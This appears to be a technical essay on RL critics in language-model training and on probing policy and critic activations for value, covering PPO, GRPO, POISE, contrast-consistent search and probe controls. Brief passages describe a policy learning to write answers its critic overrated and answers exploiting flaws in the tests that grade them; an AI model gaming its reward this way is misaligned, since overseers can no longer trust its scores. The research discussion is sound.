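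The second change matters because language-model episodes are long. If the critic's targets use $\lambda=0.95$, the share of the final reward that directly reaches a token 1,000 places earlier is $0.95^{1000}$, or about $5\times10^{-23}$. In practice, the critic then learns its estimates early in an answer only from its own later estimates. Setting the critic's $\lambda$ to 1 avoids this, and the policy can keep a lower $\lambda$ to reduce noise.

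VAPO, a method from the same group, also adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length $H$ of each answer:

$$\lambda(H)=1-\frac{1}{\alpha H}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, $\lambda$ is 0.998 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.9998 for a 10,000-token answer. In both cases, the complete return has a weight of about 14% at the first token. A larger $\alpha$ makes the policy's training depend less on the critic.

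*S3AC* adopts both ideas and addresses two further problems. One is that the critic's early training data may contain too few long, correct answers, which a larger dataset doesn't necessarily fix. The other is the new output layer, whose gradients dominate early training. If this layer starts with random weights of ordinary size, its first forecasts can be far outside the range of the rewards. For example, if the activations have norm 200 and the weights have typical size 0.02, the first forecasts would be around 4 in size, although the reward is only 0 or 1. *S3AC* sets the typical weight size to $1/(H+1)$, where $H$ is now the number of activations. With 4,096 activations, that reduces the first forecasts to about 0.05.

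*T1* trains its critic for one pass over about 15,000 terminal tasks before the main training run. It judges the benefit by explained variance, which can be high even for a critic that can't distinguish good steps from bad ones, as the calculation above showed. *T1* also sets $\lambda=1$, so its critic serves only as a baseline.

Wei and colleagues list Open-Reasoner-Zero and VAPO among the critic-based methods that have reported strong results compared with GRPO, which replaces the critic with the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. They point out that such comparisons usually use only one batch size, and they ran more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, to see when a critic helps. They describe an update by how closely it points in the direction of the true policy gradient. For a batch of $B$ answers, the expected cosine of the angle between the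 two is roughly

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Here $\nu$ measures noise, and $c$ is the cosine with an unlimited batch. Errors in a critic that the policy relies on can lower $c$, and no amount of data makes up for this. Suppose a method with a critic has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=100$, and one without has $c=1$ and $\nu=1000$. With 64 answers per batch, the cosine is 0.50 with the critic and 0.25 without it. With 4,096 answers, it is 0.79 with the critic and 0.90 without it, so the critic helps at the smaller batch size and hurts at the larger one.

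The training results mostly fit this pattern. For a model with 4 billion parameters on terminal tasks, PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512 attempts, and the two were within 0.6 points at 2,048. In maths, a version of PPO that relied heavily on the critic ($\alpha=0.1$) fell behind GRPO at batch sizes of 1,024 and above, while versions with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\alpha=1.5$ tied with it. So the critic's estimates were useful when data was scarce, but their errors held back a policy that relied heavily on them.

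Wei and colleagues measured the angles only in simulated control tasks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the updates that relied heavily on the critic pointed further from the true gradient as training went on. Removing bootstrapping altogether, which left the critic only as a baseline, made almost no difference compared with $\alpha=1.5$. The success of those policies is therefore poor evidence that their critics could tell good actions from bad ones.

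### Smaller critics

A critic can be much smaller than its policy, even for reasoning tasks. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) tested critics and policies from the Qwen3 family. A single critic with 1.7 billion parameters could guide a policy with 8 billion but not one with 14 billion. A critic with 4 billion parameters could guide the larger policy, and so could a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter critics trained with the paper's proposed method. Averaging the two critics' estimates worked better than taking the lower one.

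How much larger a policy can be than its critic evidently depends on the task. The largest InstructGPT policy was 29 times the size of its critic, whereas here a ratio of about eight was too much for a single critic. Predicting the score a reward model will give a short answer may require less knowledge than predicting whether a long argument will reach a correct conclusion.

Small critics weaken the case for probing the critic instead of the policy. The 1.7-billion-parameter critic successfully trained a policy almost five times its size, which had presumably learned many facts in pretraining that the critic had not. If a probe failed to find one of these facts in the critic, that would be very weak evidence that the policy didn't know it.

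### Using the critic to choose text

Liu and colleagues kept the critic after training and used it to choose what the model wrote. If this improves the output, the critic seems to supply something the policy's own choices did not express. But the method also uses a lot of extra computation per token, which might explain the improvement by itself.

Their method, PPO-MCTS, builds a tree of possible continuations before it commits to a token. In each of up to 50 simulations, it moves down the tree by choosing the token $a$ that maximises

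$$Q(s,a)+c_{\text{puct}}\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s')},$$

where $s'$ is the text after adding $a$, $N$ counts earlier visits, and the constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much the search explores. The first term favours tokens that have led to high values. The second favours tokens that the policy considers likely and the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new piece of text, the critic scores it, and the search averages that score into the values of all the shorter texts leading to it. After the last simulation, the method picks the next token mainly by how often the search visited it.

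Liu and colleagues tested several variants on GPT-2 large, which is small by current standards. The model had to continue negative prompts with up to 20 tokens of positive text, and a sentiment classifier served as the reward model.

| How the method chose the text | Positive continuations |
|---|---|
| Sampling from the policy | 52.4% |
| Best of 50 samples, chosen by the critic | 51.5% |
| Best of 50 samples, chosen by the reward model | 72.2% |
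| Critic scores each possible next token, no search tree | 62.5% |
| Tree search with the reward model | 81.0% |
| Tree search with the critic | 86.7% |
| Sampling after additional training (nine times the original amount) | 86.3% |
| The same additional training, plus tree search with the critic | 96.2% |

The extra search clearly matters, since tree search still achieved 83% of the gain when the reward model replaced the critic. A version with one simulation and one candidate token reached 64.1%. It could only follow the policy's most likely token, so the critic had no influence on the result. Some of the improvement may therefore come from avoiding the unlikely tokens that ordinary sampling sometimes picks. Ten simulations and ten candidates raised the figure from 64.1% to 79.0%.

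Search doesn't explain all of the improvement, however. With the same search method, using the critic scored 5.7 points higher than using the reward model. The critic also helped without tree search, although the text became much less fluent. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, search improved the average reward only when the critic guided it, and the improvement was small. The average was 1.718 with ordinary decoding, 1.700 for search with the reward model and 1.753 for search with the critic.

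A cleaner test would run the same search with an evaluator that gives every text the same score. The reward model isn't such a control, because it also contains information about what earns reward. Liu and colleagues did not include a constant-score run, so their results don't show exactly how much the search contributed.

The critic's failure to choose among 50 finished samples may be due to PPO training it on unfinished text. Liu and colleagues note that the critic's output for a complete text has no training target. If this explains the failure, it shows little about what the critic knows at earlier positions.

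The row for additional training shows that, with enough further training, the policy did almost as well by ordinary sampling as the original policy did with search, though its text was less fluent. Much of what the critic contributed was therefore probably information about reward that the policy's choices didn't yet reflect. An accurate critic can help any policy that isn't yet optimal, even if both networks represent the same facts, because an agent that always takes the action with the highest exact Q does at least as well as the policy that Q describes.

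### Training a policy on the critic alone

A more recent experiment uses no search at run time. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) takes a policy and its critic from an ordinary PPO run on maths problems, freezes the critic and calibrates its estimates. It then continues training the policy with these estimates as the only reward, no longer using the correct answers.

When the experimenters converted the critic's estimate to pass or fail and limited answers to 5,120 tokens, the policy matched one trained with the correct answers. The critic could also judge truncated answers about as accurately as complete ones. It evidently held information about which of the policy's attempts would succeed, and training could shift the policy toward those attempts. Some of the gain could have come from reinforcement learning making the policy's most common answers more common, which can also raise scores but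 needs little information from the critic.

When the policy instead trained on the exact estimate, it first overtook the policy trained with correct answers and then lost the gain. A likely explanation is that it learned to write answers that the critic overrated. The critic's errors can therefore affect the policy's behaviour too, and the policy can exploit such an error without representing it as an error.

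The policy may have had the critic's information despite these results and the decoding results. Its activations may encode how likely an answer is to succeed even if that information doesn't affect the next token. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) supports this possibility. It found that a simple probe on the policy's activations and token uncertainties predicted reward about as well as a separately trained critic.

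## Language models trained without a critic

Many language models were trained without a critic, so there is none to compare with a probe on the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) updates the policy much as PPO does, but it takes its baseline from a group of answers to the same prompt rather than from a critic.

### A group of eight answers

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to one maths problem, and a checking program gives a reward of 1 to the three correct answers and 0 to the five wrong ones. The average reward is 0.375, and this is the baseline. Subtracting it leaves each correct answer with an advantage of $+0.625$ and each wrong answer with $-0.375$. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

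$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is 0.484, so the advantages become $+1.29$ and $-0.77$. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and the policy update is clipped, as in PPO.

Wei and colleagues point out that the division gives more weight to some groups than to others. If only one of the eight answers were correct, dividing would raise its advantage from 0.875 to 2.65. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out.

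The training program computes the 0.375 by averaging eight rewards. No network produces it, so there is no critic whose activations could be probed. It is also a crude estimate of the policy's success rate on the problem. If the true rate is 37.5%, the average of eight rewards will typically be off by about 17 percentage points.

The average also estimates value only at the prompt, not at later points in the answer. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) notes that a group baseline can't adapt to particular states or assign credit within an episode. If a wrong answer has nine sound steps and one mistake, the tokens in all ten steps get the same advantage of $-0.77$.

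Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in 2024, and DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) recounts this history and points out that the policy learns nothing about the reward from a group whose answers are all correct or all wrong, because every advantage is then zero. This happens often on hard problems. At a success rate of 5%, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer.

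### RLOO and DAPO

RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. In the group above, the baseline is 2/7 for a correct answer and 3/7 for a wrong one, which gives advantages of $+0.714$ and $-0.429$. These are exactly 8/7 of GRPO's advantages before its division, so for a fixed group size the two methods differ only in step size and in that division. With two answers per prompt, each answer's baseline is the other's reward.

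DAPO keeps GRPO's baseline and changes four other things:

- It lets unlikely tokens gain more probability in one update.
- It leaves out prompts whose answers are all correct or all wrong.
- It averages the loss over tokens, so long answers count for more than short ones.
- It penalises answers that run past the length limit.

None of these changes adds a network that estimates value. Another critic-free method, *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), keeps a table with a running estimate of the policy's success rate on each prompt. The table contains no information about prompts the policy hasn't tried yet.

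### Open models with and without critics

Wei and colleagues write that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, citing memory, simpler code and unreliable value estimates. The claim appears in their paper's introduction and isn't based on a count of models. At least one large open model, GLM-5.2, is an exception. It has 750 billion parameters, about 40 billion of them active for any one token. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that its training on agentic tasks used their method, SAO, which has a separate critic.

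They went back to a critic because groups are awkward for long tasks. A group can't be used for training until its slowest rollout (one complete attempt by the policy) finishes, and by then the policy has changed. Some environments also allow only one attempt at each task. SAO uses a single rollout per prompt, so it has no group to average. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, when Hou and colleagues replaced the critic with the average of the last eight rewards for each prompt, the policy did clearly worse. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, SAO scored 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for GRPO with the same clipping.

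SAO's critic is an unusual one to probe because its attention layers were frozen. Hou and colleagues found that these layers made training unstable, so they trained only other layers. In their maths experiments, the policy and critic started from the same fine-tuned model, so the critic's attention layers stayed as they were in that model while the policy's kept changing.

Simulated control tasks also suggest that critics are more useful for long tasks. Wei and colleagues found that on HalfCheetah, GRPO overtook PPO at a batch of 16 attempts when episodes lasted 5 actions. In 200-action episodes, PPO still led at 65,536 attempts unless it relied very heavily on the critic. But once GRPO matched PPO's results, it needed less computation, so developers who can run large batches have a reason to do without a critic.

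A researcher without a critic may be missing less than it seems. *Hista and Numca* (2026) compared a PPO critic's estimates for partial answers with the group average. The critic was no better than the average on data it hadn't trained on, and only slightly better after training on the same data. Its estimates had mostly collapsed towards the average for each prompt. This fits with Kazemnejad and colleagues' finding that a PPO critic failed to rank steps.

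### Substitutes for the missing critic

Developers can fit a critic to the finished policy's rollouts afterwards, just as they can refit an outdated one. This critic is a new model that has learned about the policy from outside. Suppose the policy often drops a digit when it copies a long number. After training on many of these failures, the critic will predict a low reward for any problem with long numbers, even though the policy itself may have no representation of this weakness.

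If the new critic starts as a copy of the policy, a sensible control would be to run the same probe on the copy before fitting. Any fact the probe finds then was already in the policy. Facts that appear only after fitting may have come from the rollouts, but fitting can also make existing information easier for a simple probe to detect.

Sampling needs no second network. VinePPO replaced the critic during training with fresh continuations from the policy, and this works just as well on a finished policy. It shows what the policy does from a given point, but not what information the policy uses. It also takes many samples, because halving the error requires four times as many. At a success rate of 50%, the typical error is 0.18 with 8 samples and 0.03 with 256. The results are still valuable as a reference for checking the other methods.

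The remaining option is to read value from the policy's own activations, which is the only one of these options that gives direct evidence about what the policy encodes. *Hista and Numca* does this without training a probe. It estimates a state's value by averaging the returns of the states with the most similar activations. This method needs many rollouts per prompt to find enough similar states, while a trained probe needs fewer.

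### POISE

Choi, Ahn and colleagues built a training method called POISE around their probe on the policy, which predicted reward about as well as a critic. They wanted a baseline that needs neither a second large network nor a large group of answers. POISE was first released in May 2026, and the results below come from the October revision unless noted.

For Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, the probe takes 5,123 numbers as input. Most are activations from layer 19, averaged separately over the last ten tokens of the prompt and the last ten tokens of the model's reasoning. The other three are statistics of token entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The probe is a ridge regression, meaning a weighted sum of its inputs with a penalty on large weights, and its output is clipped to between 0 and 1.

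A baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged only if it doesn't depend on the action. Here the action is the whole answer, so a probe that uses the answer's reasoning activations breaks this condition. If the probe were perfectly accurate, it would predict 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one. Every advantage would then be zero, and the policy would learn nothing.

POISE therefore has the policy write two independent answers to each prompt and swaps their predictions. With $\phi^{(1)}$ and $\phi^{(2)}$ for the probe's inputs from the two answers, and $g$ for the probe,

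$$A^{(1)}=r^{(1)}-g(\phi^{(2)}),\qquad A^{(2)}=r^{(2)}-g(\phi^{(1)}).$$

Given the prompt, the second answer carries no information about which tokens the first one contains, so the baseline is valid again. When Choi and colleagues removed the swap, the average score on seven maths benchmarks fell from 50.1 to 40.7, compared with 25.8 for the untrained model.

The probe's training examples are swapped too. It learns to predict the second answer's reward from the first answer's activations, and the reverse. Since the two answers are independent given the prompt $x$, the best it can do is

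$$\mathbb{E}\big[r^{(2)}\mid\phi^{(1)}\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[V(x)\mid\phi^{(1)}\big],$$

where $V(x)$ is the policy's success rate on the prompt. So POISE reads how likely the policy is to solve this problem, judged after one attempt. Its accuracy is no evidence that the policy knows whether that particular attempt went wrong.

POISE keeps refitting the probe to recent examples because the policy changes during training. The reward for Qwen3-4B rose from about 0.45 to 0.65 in the first 100 steps, while the probe's average error stayed between about 0.28 and 0.33. These figures don't show how long a probe would remain accurate without refitting, which matters to anyone who fits a probe at one stage of training and uses it at another.

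### The comparison with a critic

Choi and colleagues also tested the probe apart from training, by fitting separate critics to the rollouts of finished policies. Each critic started from the same pretrained model as the policy, received only the prompt, and learned to predict the success rate. They trained the probe and the critic on the same 4,096 examples and scored both against success rates over eight fresh answers to new prompts.

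On one set of maths problems, the probe on Qwen3-4B reached a correlation of 0.870 with the measured success rates, compared with 0.676 for the critic. Across 20 combinations of model and task, the probe had the higher correlation in 18 and the lower average error in 16. On the largest policy, GPT-OSS-120B, the probe did better on both measures in four of five tasks.

But the probe had seen more than the critic. It received activations and entropies from an actual attempt at the problem, and an attempt that hesitates is a good sign that the problem is hard. A further test on Qwen3-4B gave the probe one kind of input at a time:

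| Input to the probe | Correlation with success rate | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on the prompt | 0.569 | 0.234 |
| Activations on the reasoning | 0.821 | 0.132 |
| Average token entropy | 0.780 | 0.152 |
| Length of the answer | 0.494 | 0.251 |

When the probe was given only the prompt, like the critic, its correlation was lower than the critic's 0.676, but its average error was still better than the critic's 0.262. The comparison is rough because the full probe's score differed between the two tests, at about 0.834 in this one and 0.870 in the other. Still, most of the probe's lead probably came from having access to the attempt.

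The critic also had only 4,096 examples to train its billions of weights. On coding problems its correlation for Qwen3-4B was only 0.056, so it had learned almost nothing. A critic in a full PPO run is trained on far more answers. The result is therefore better evidence that expected reward is easy to read from the policy than that critics are bad at predicting it.

The entropy row matters most for what the policy "knows". Anyone who can see the policy's output probabilities can compute their entropy without access to the network's activations. Entropy alone achieves most of the full probe's accuracy. The activations determine the output probabilities, so a probe on the activations may partly be recovering the same uncertainty.

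The policy's uncertainty about the next token is a property of its choices, so it is trivially tied to what the policy does. This doesn't mean that the policy predicts its reward and chooses differently because of the prediction. Choi and colleagues showed that expected reward can be decoded from the policy's activations, but they didn't alter those activations to see whether the answers changed, so their results leave open whether the policy uses this information.

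Their test of different layers is hard to interpret for the same reason. The correlation was between 0.807 and 0.834 at every layer they tried, including the first. It would be surprising if the first layer already encoded how hard a maths problem is. But the probe still received the entropy statistics as input in each run, and those alone can explain most of the correlation.

### Whether the probe helps training

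In the main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on problems from six areas, including maths, code and logic. Each method used the same number of answers per update. The scores are averages over 17 benchmarks:

| Method | Answers per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 50.16 | 34.79 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.42 | 48.32 |
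| DAPO | 8 | 56.75 | 47.96 |
| PPO with a token-level critic | 1 | 57.24 | 49.33 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.10 | 49.92 |

DAPO spends its 512 answers per update on 64 prompts, and POISE spreads the same number over 256. If $B$ is the total number of answers and $m$ the number per prompt, the noise in the gradient with a fixed baseline is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat g)=\frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma_w+\frac{m}{B}\,\Sigma_b,$$

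where $\Sigma_w$ is the variation between answers to the same prompt and $\Sigma_b$ the variation between prompts. Going from eight answers per prompt to two cuts the second term by three-quarters. So POISE could beat DAPO even if its probe were mediocre.

RLOO is a better control for measuring what the probe contributes, because it also uses two answers per prompt. POISE beat it by 1.68 points on Qwen3-4B and 1.60 on OLMo. This is because RLOO gets no training signal when both answers receive the same reward, which happens 53% of the time at a success rate of 37.5%. In those cases, a probe that predicts 0.375 still gives both answers a useful advantage.

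POISE's lead over PPO is less convincing. In the maths setting, POISE scored 50.1 and PPO with a token-level critic scored 49.3. In the main experiment on Qwen3-4B, the whole lead comes from the two logic benchmarks, where POISE averaged 22.28 and PPO 13.50. Without them, PPO would be about 0.2 points ahead. On OLMo, the lead likewise comes from the two science benchmarks. The probe seems to have been about as useful as a full-size critic, and it takes far less compute to train.

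The May version reported training only on maths and made a more modest claim. Its project page shows DAPO slightly ahead of POISE on Qwen3-4B, at 50.8% against 50.0%, but DAPO took 49 hours, compared with 36 for POISE.

The probe's usefulness in training also doesn't show how much information the policy's activations contain. The maths policy still reached 46.3 when the probe's only input was token entropy, compared with 48.7 when its only input was the reasoning activations.

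### Other probes for difficulty and correctness

POISE's probe is used only after the model has made an attempt, but other researchers have predicted success before the model writes anything. Choi and colleagues cite several recent examples. *No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado et al., 2026) predicts accuracy from the question alone, and *The LLM Already Knows* (Zhu et al., 2025) estimates how difficult a question is for the model.

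*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a linear probe on a single activation vector, taken at the last token of the prompt, predicted with an AUC of 0.881 whether the model's first program would pass its tests. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, and prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657. The probe therefore picked up much more than length, but other visible signs of difficulty, such as the topic, could still explain a lot of its success.

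This kind of signal can get harder to read when the model reasons for longer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tried to predict whether the majority of five answers from GPT-OSS-20B, at its high reasoning setting, would be right. A linear probe had an AUC of 0.64 and a small neural network reached 0.76, so some of the information was still there in a form that a linear probe misses. But when predicting the success rate itself, the small network's performance fell even more than the linear probe's, which suggests that the information may really have become less accessible.

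Some probes follow an answer as it develops, which is closer to what a token-level critic does. *Internal Value Functions* uses a reasoning model's activations to estimate how likely a partial chain of reasoning is to reach the correct answer. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) looks for individual neurons. According to Choi and colleagues' summary, it identifies some whose activations predict the state value and others that track the one-step error $\delta_t$. If that holds up, a policy can contain quantities similar to both of those that a critic supplies in training.

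*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) has the most careful test of what such probes add. A looped model passes its activations through the same layers several times. Using the activations over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct. The test included only the 412 answers that hadn't stated a result by that point. The probe had an AUC of 0.758, while surface features of the text gave 0.515, which is close to guessing. Only 45 of these answers were wrong, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Its reported range, presumably a 95% interval, is 0.129 to 0.365.

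However, a language model fine-tuned to read the same text predicted correctness better than the surface features did, and across questions the activations didn't beat it. Any capable reader could therefore have inferred much of what the probe found from the question and the first few lines. A weaker signal remained when comparing two answers to the same question, where difficulty is the same for both. This signal is more likely to reflect something the policy represents about its own attempt.

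All of these probes also predicted success, which is unusually easy to label because a program can mark thousands of maths answers or run thousands of unit tests. Nobody has a comparable supply of labels for whether a policy has noticed a flaw in the tests that mark its answers. Even a perfectly accurate probe for expected reward need not distinguish an answer that exploits the flaw from an honest correct answer, because both earn the same reward.

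## How to test whether a fact found in the critic drives the policy

POISE left open whether the policy uses the expected reward that a probe can decode from its activations. So did a study of the internal workings of both the actor and the critic in a single agent.

### Searching for value in a Pong agent

Dumas, Laurito and colleagues trained PPO agents to play Pong, then searched for the value of the game state in the separate policy and critic networks of their most capable agent. They expected the policy to need some internal representation of value to choose its actions. They describe the work, published on LessWrong some time after 2022, as an initial exploration.

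Their main tool was an adaptation of contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS for language models. Training without labels is attractive for finding latent knowledge because people can't label situations they don't understand.

CCS starts from contrast pairs. For the question "Are cats mammals?", the language model reads one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No". A probe turns the activations for the two texts into $p^+$ and $p^-$, the probabilities that each is true. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

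$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is a consistency loss, which penalizes the two probabilities for not adding up to 1, since exactly one of the two answers is true. The second term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of $0.01+0.04=0.05$, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Before training, the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't just detect the last word.

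Across five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrong answers in front of each question. This cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed above 80%.

For Pong, Dumas and colleagues used the two players' views of the same moment as a contrast pair. One player's gain is the other's loss, so if $s$ is one view and $\bar s$ the other, the values should satisfy $v(s)=-v(\bar s)$. Their loss has the form

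$$L=L_{\text{consistency}}+w\,L_{\text{informative}}.$$

The consistency term pushes the two outputs to be equal and opposite. The informative term, with weight $w$, penalises the trivial solution of giving 0 to both.

The unsupervised probe found directions that behaved like value in the critic's late layers, at least with some versions of the informative term. In the policy network, only a supervised probe found value, while the unsupervised probe found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching.

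The loss helps explain this. A feature that is $+1$ when the ball is on the player's own side is $-1$ in the opponent's view, so it satisfies the consistency condition perfectly. It is also almost always far from zero, while the value estimates were usually near zero because this critic mostly predicted an even game until the ball had passed a player. The ball's side therefore gives a lower loss than value does. Reducing $w$ didn't help much.

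*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the same weakness in language models. After normalisation removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge. Dumas and colleagues also tried normalising their Pong activations but never tested this thoroughly.

The supervised result is also limited because the probe's labels were the outputs of the critic's value head, not the returns that followed. It shows only that the policy's activations can predict what the critic outputs. If that output depends mostly on whether the ball has passed a player, a probe can predict it from the ball's position, which is visible in the image. Dumas and colleagues computed no quantitative score for any of their probes and did not examine their agents with shared layers.

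The method would need a different constraint for most other games, because they have no opponent whose value is the exact negative of the agent's. Klassert, one of the four researchers, proposed comparing the policy with noisier versions of itself. A near-optimal policy should have a higher value than a noisy copy in the same state, and a probe could be trained on this inequality without any reward data.

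### The steps of a better test

Suppose a probe on a Pong critic recovers the height at which the ball will reach the agent's paddle. The image doesn't show this directly, so a network has to work it out from the ball's position and motion. A test of whether the arrival height drives the policy would then go as follows:

1. Decode the arrival height from the critic on games outside the probe's training set.
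2. Decode it from the policy with a matched probe.
3. Measure how much of each probe's success comes from the probe itself.
4. Change the arrival height that the policy's activations represent, and see whether the paddle moves to the new place.

A matched probe has the same form as the critic's probe and trains on the same moments of the same games. If the two networks' layers differ in width, the researcher should first compress both to the same number of dimensions, because a probe with more inputs can fit the data more easily. Each game should go entirely into either the training set or the test set, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

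The policy needs its own probe because two networks that started from different random weights are unlikely to store the same fact in the same direction. The critic's probe would usually fail on the policy even if both networks encoded the arrival height.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much of a task a probe can learn by itself. Their probes read activations from ELMo, an early language model, and labelled each word with its part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed, so "ran" might always count as a preposition. No network has a reason to represent these labels, so a probe has to memorise them. They define

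$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on parts of speech, but the larger one could have learned almost any labelling. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on parts of speech.

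In their comparison of two ELMo layers, the linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). A probe may likewise score higher on the critic than on the policy simply because the critic stores raw inputs in a form that makes memorising easier.

For Pong, a similar control would divide the screen into small cells and give each cell a random "arrival height". A probe could learn these labels only by memorising which height goes with each ball position. A probe may also predict a fact from how much time has passed, since many things become more likely as a game goes on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) handles a similar problem in language models by shuffling the real labels among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning, so a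 control probe can still use position but nothing else. All 50 of its main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

Low selectivity doesn't prove that a network lacks a fact. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels is due entirely to the probe. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task, although other tests in the paper suggested that the probe itself learned unusually little of the task. A probe can look up a word's random label only if the activations identify the word, so control accuracy partly measures how easily the word can be read from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes only that low selectivity leaves the source of a probe's success unknown.

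It also helps to train the same probe on the raw observation and on an untrained copy of the network. If the probe does much better on the trained policy than on either of these, the policy's training has probably made the fact easier to read.

### Information that is present but unused

Even a perfect set of controls can't show that a network uses a fact. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. A probe on one such model still told past from present with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% on a model trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing.

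Most of this information came from the word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each word and had been learned earlier from other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same kind of model from random embeddings instead, the accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. If a critic and a policy started from the same language model, matched probes may likewise find a fact that both inherited but neither uses.

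In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested what a network uses by removing information and observing the effect. They trained a linear probe to find a property in the activations of the language model BERT, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they had BERT predict words from what was left.

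| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | BERT's word accuracy before | After removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT evidently relied on parts of speech at this point in the network, but not on phrase boundaries, although a probe could find both. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage done by removing the property.

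Removing random directions is an essential control. Erasing grammatical dependency labels removed 738 directions and reduced word accuracy to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions reduced it to 12.3%. With so little of the representation left, the extra damage is weak evidence about the labels.

The result also depended on whether the input included the word BERT had to predict, as it did in those tests. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's original training, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point. Similarly, a policy may use a fact only in rare situations, so an intervention should cover the situations where the fact ought to matter.

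### Why changing a separate critic is no test

It is tempting to carry out the intervention on the critic, where the fact was easier to find. With separate networks this can't work. At deployment, the policy computes its features $z_A$ from the observation and then the action probabilities from $z_A$. The critic computes its own features $z_C$ and then a value. No computation leads from $z_C$ to the action, so

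$$\frac{\partial\,\pi_\theta(a\mid o)}{\partial z_C}=0$$

for every action $a$ and observation $o$. Someone who changed the arrival height in the critic would see the forecast change and the paddle carry on as before. The same would happen for every fact, including those the policy depends on most, so the result carries no information about the policy.

The critic does affect the policy during training. A researcher could return to an early checkpoint, keep deleting the arrival height from the critic's features as training continues, and see whether the policy still learns to anticipate the ball. This would test whether the policy needs the critic's information to learn the skill, but it wouldn't show what the finished policy uses. With PPO and complete returns, the policy might learn the skill anyway. The critic can also affect behaviour after training if developers use it to help choose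 actions, as in PPO-MCTS, but intervening on the critic then tests the combined system.

A study of Crafter, a simple two-dimensional survival game, shows how easy it is to extend a conclusion about the critic to the policy. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) edited the observations of a trained PPO agent and recorded the critic's forecasts. An agent in Crafter needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. Among four versions of an observation, the critic gave its highest forecast to the one with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% for a critic that ranked them at random.

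These edits to the critic's input give stronger evidence than a probe could, because they show that the critic's output depends on the combination of diamond and pickaxe, but they don't test the policy. One could make the same edits to the policy's input and check whether the agent walks towards the diamond more often when it has the pickaxe. Editing inputs works well for visible objects but is harder for facts that a network has to infer from several clues.

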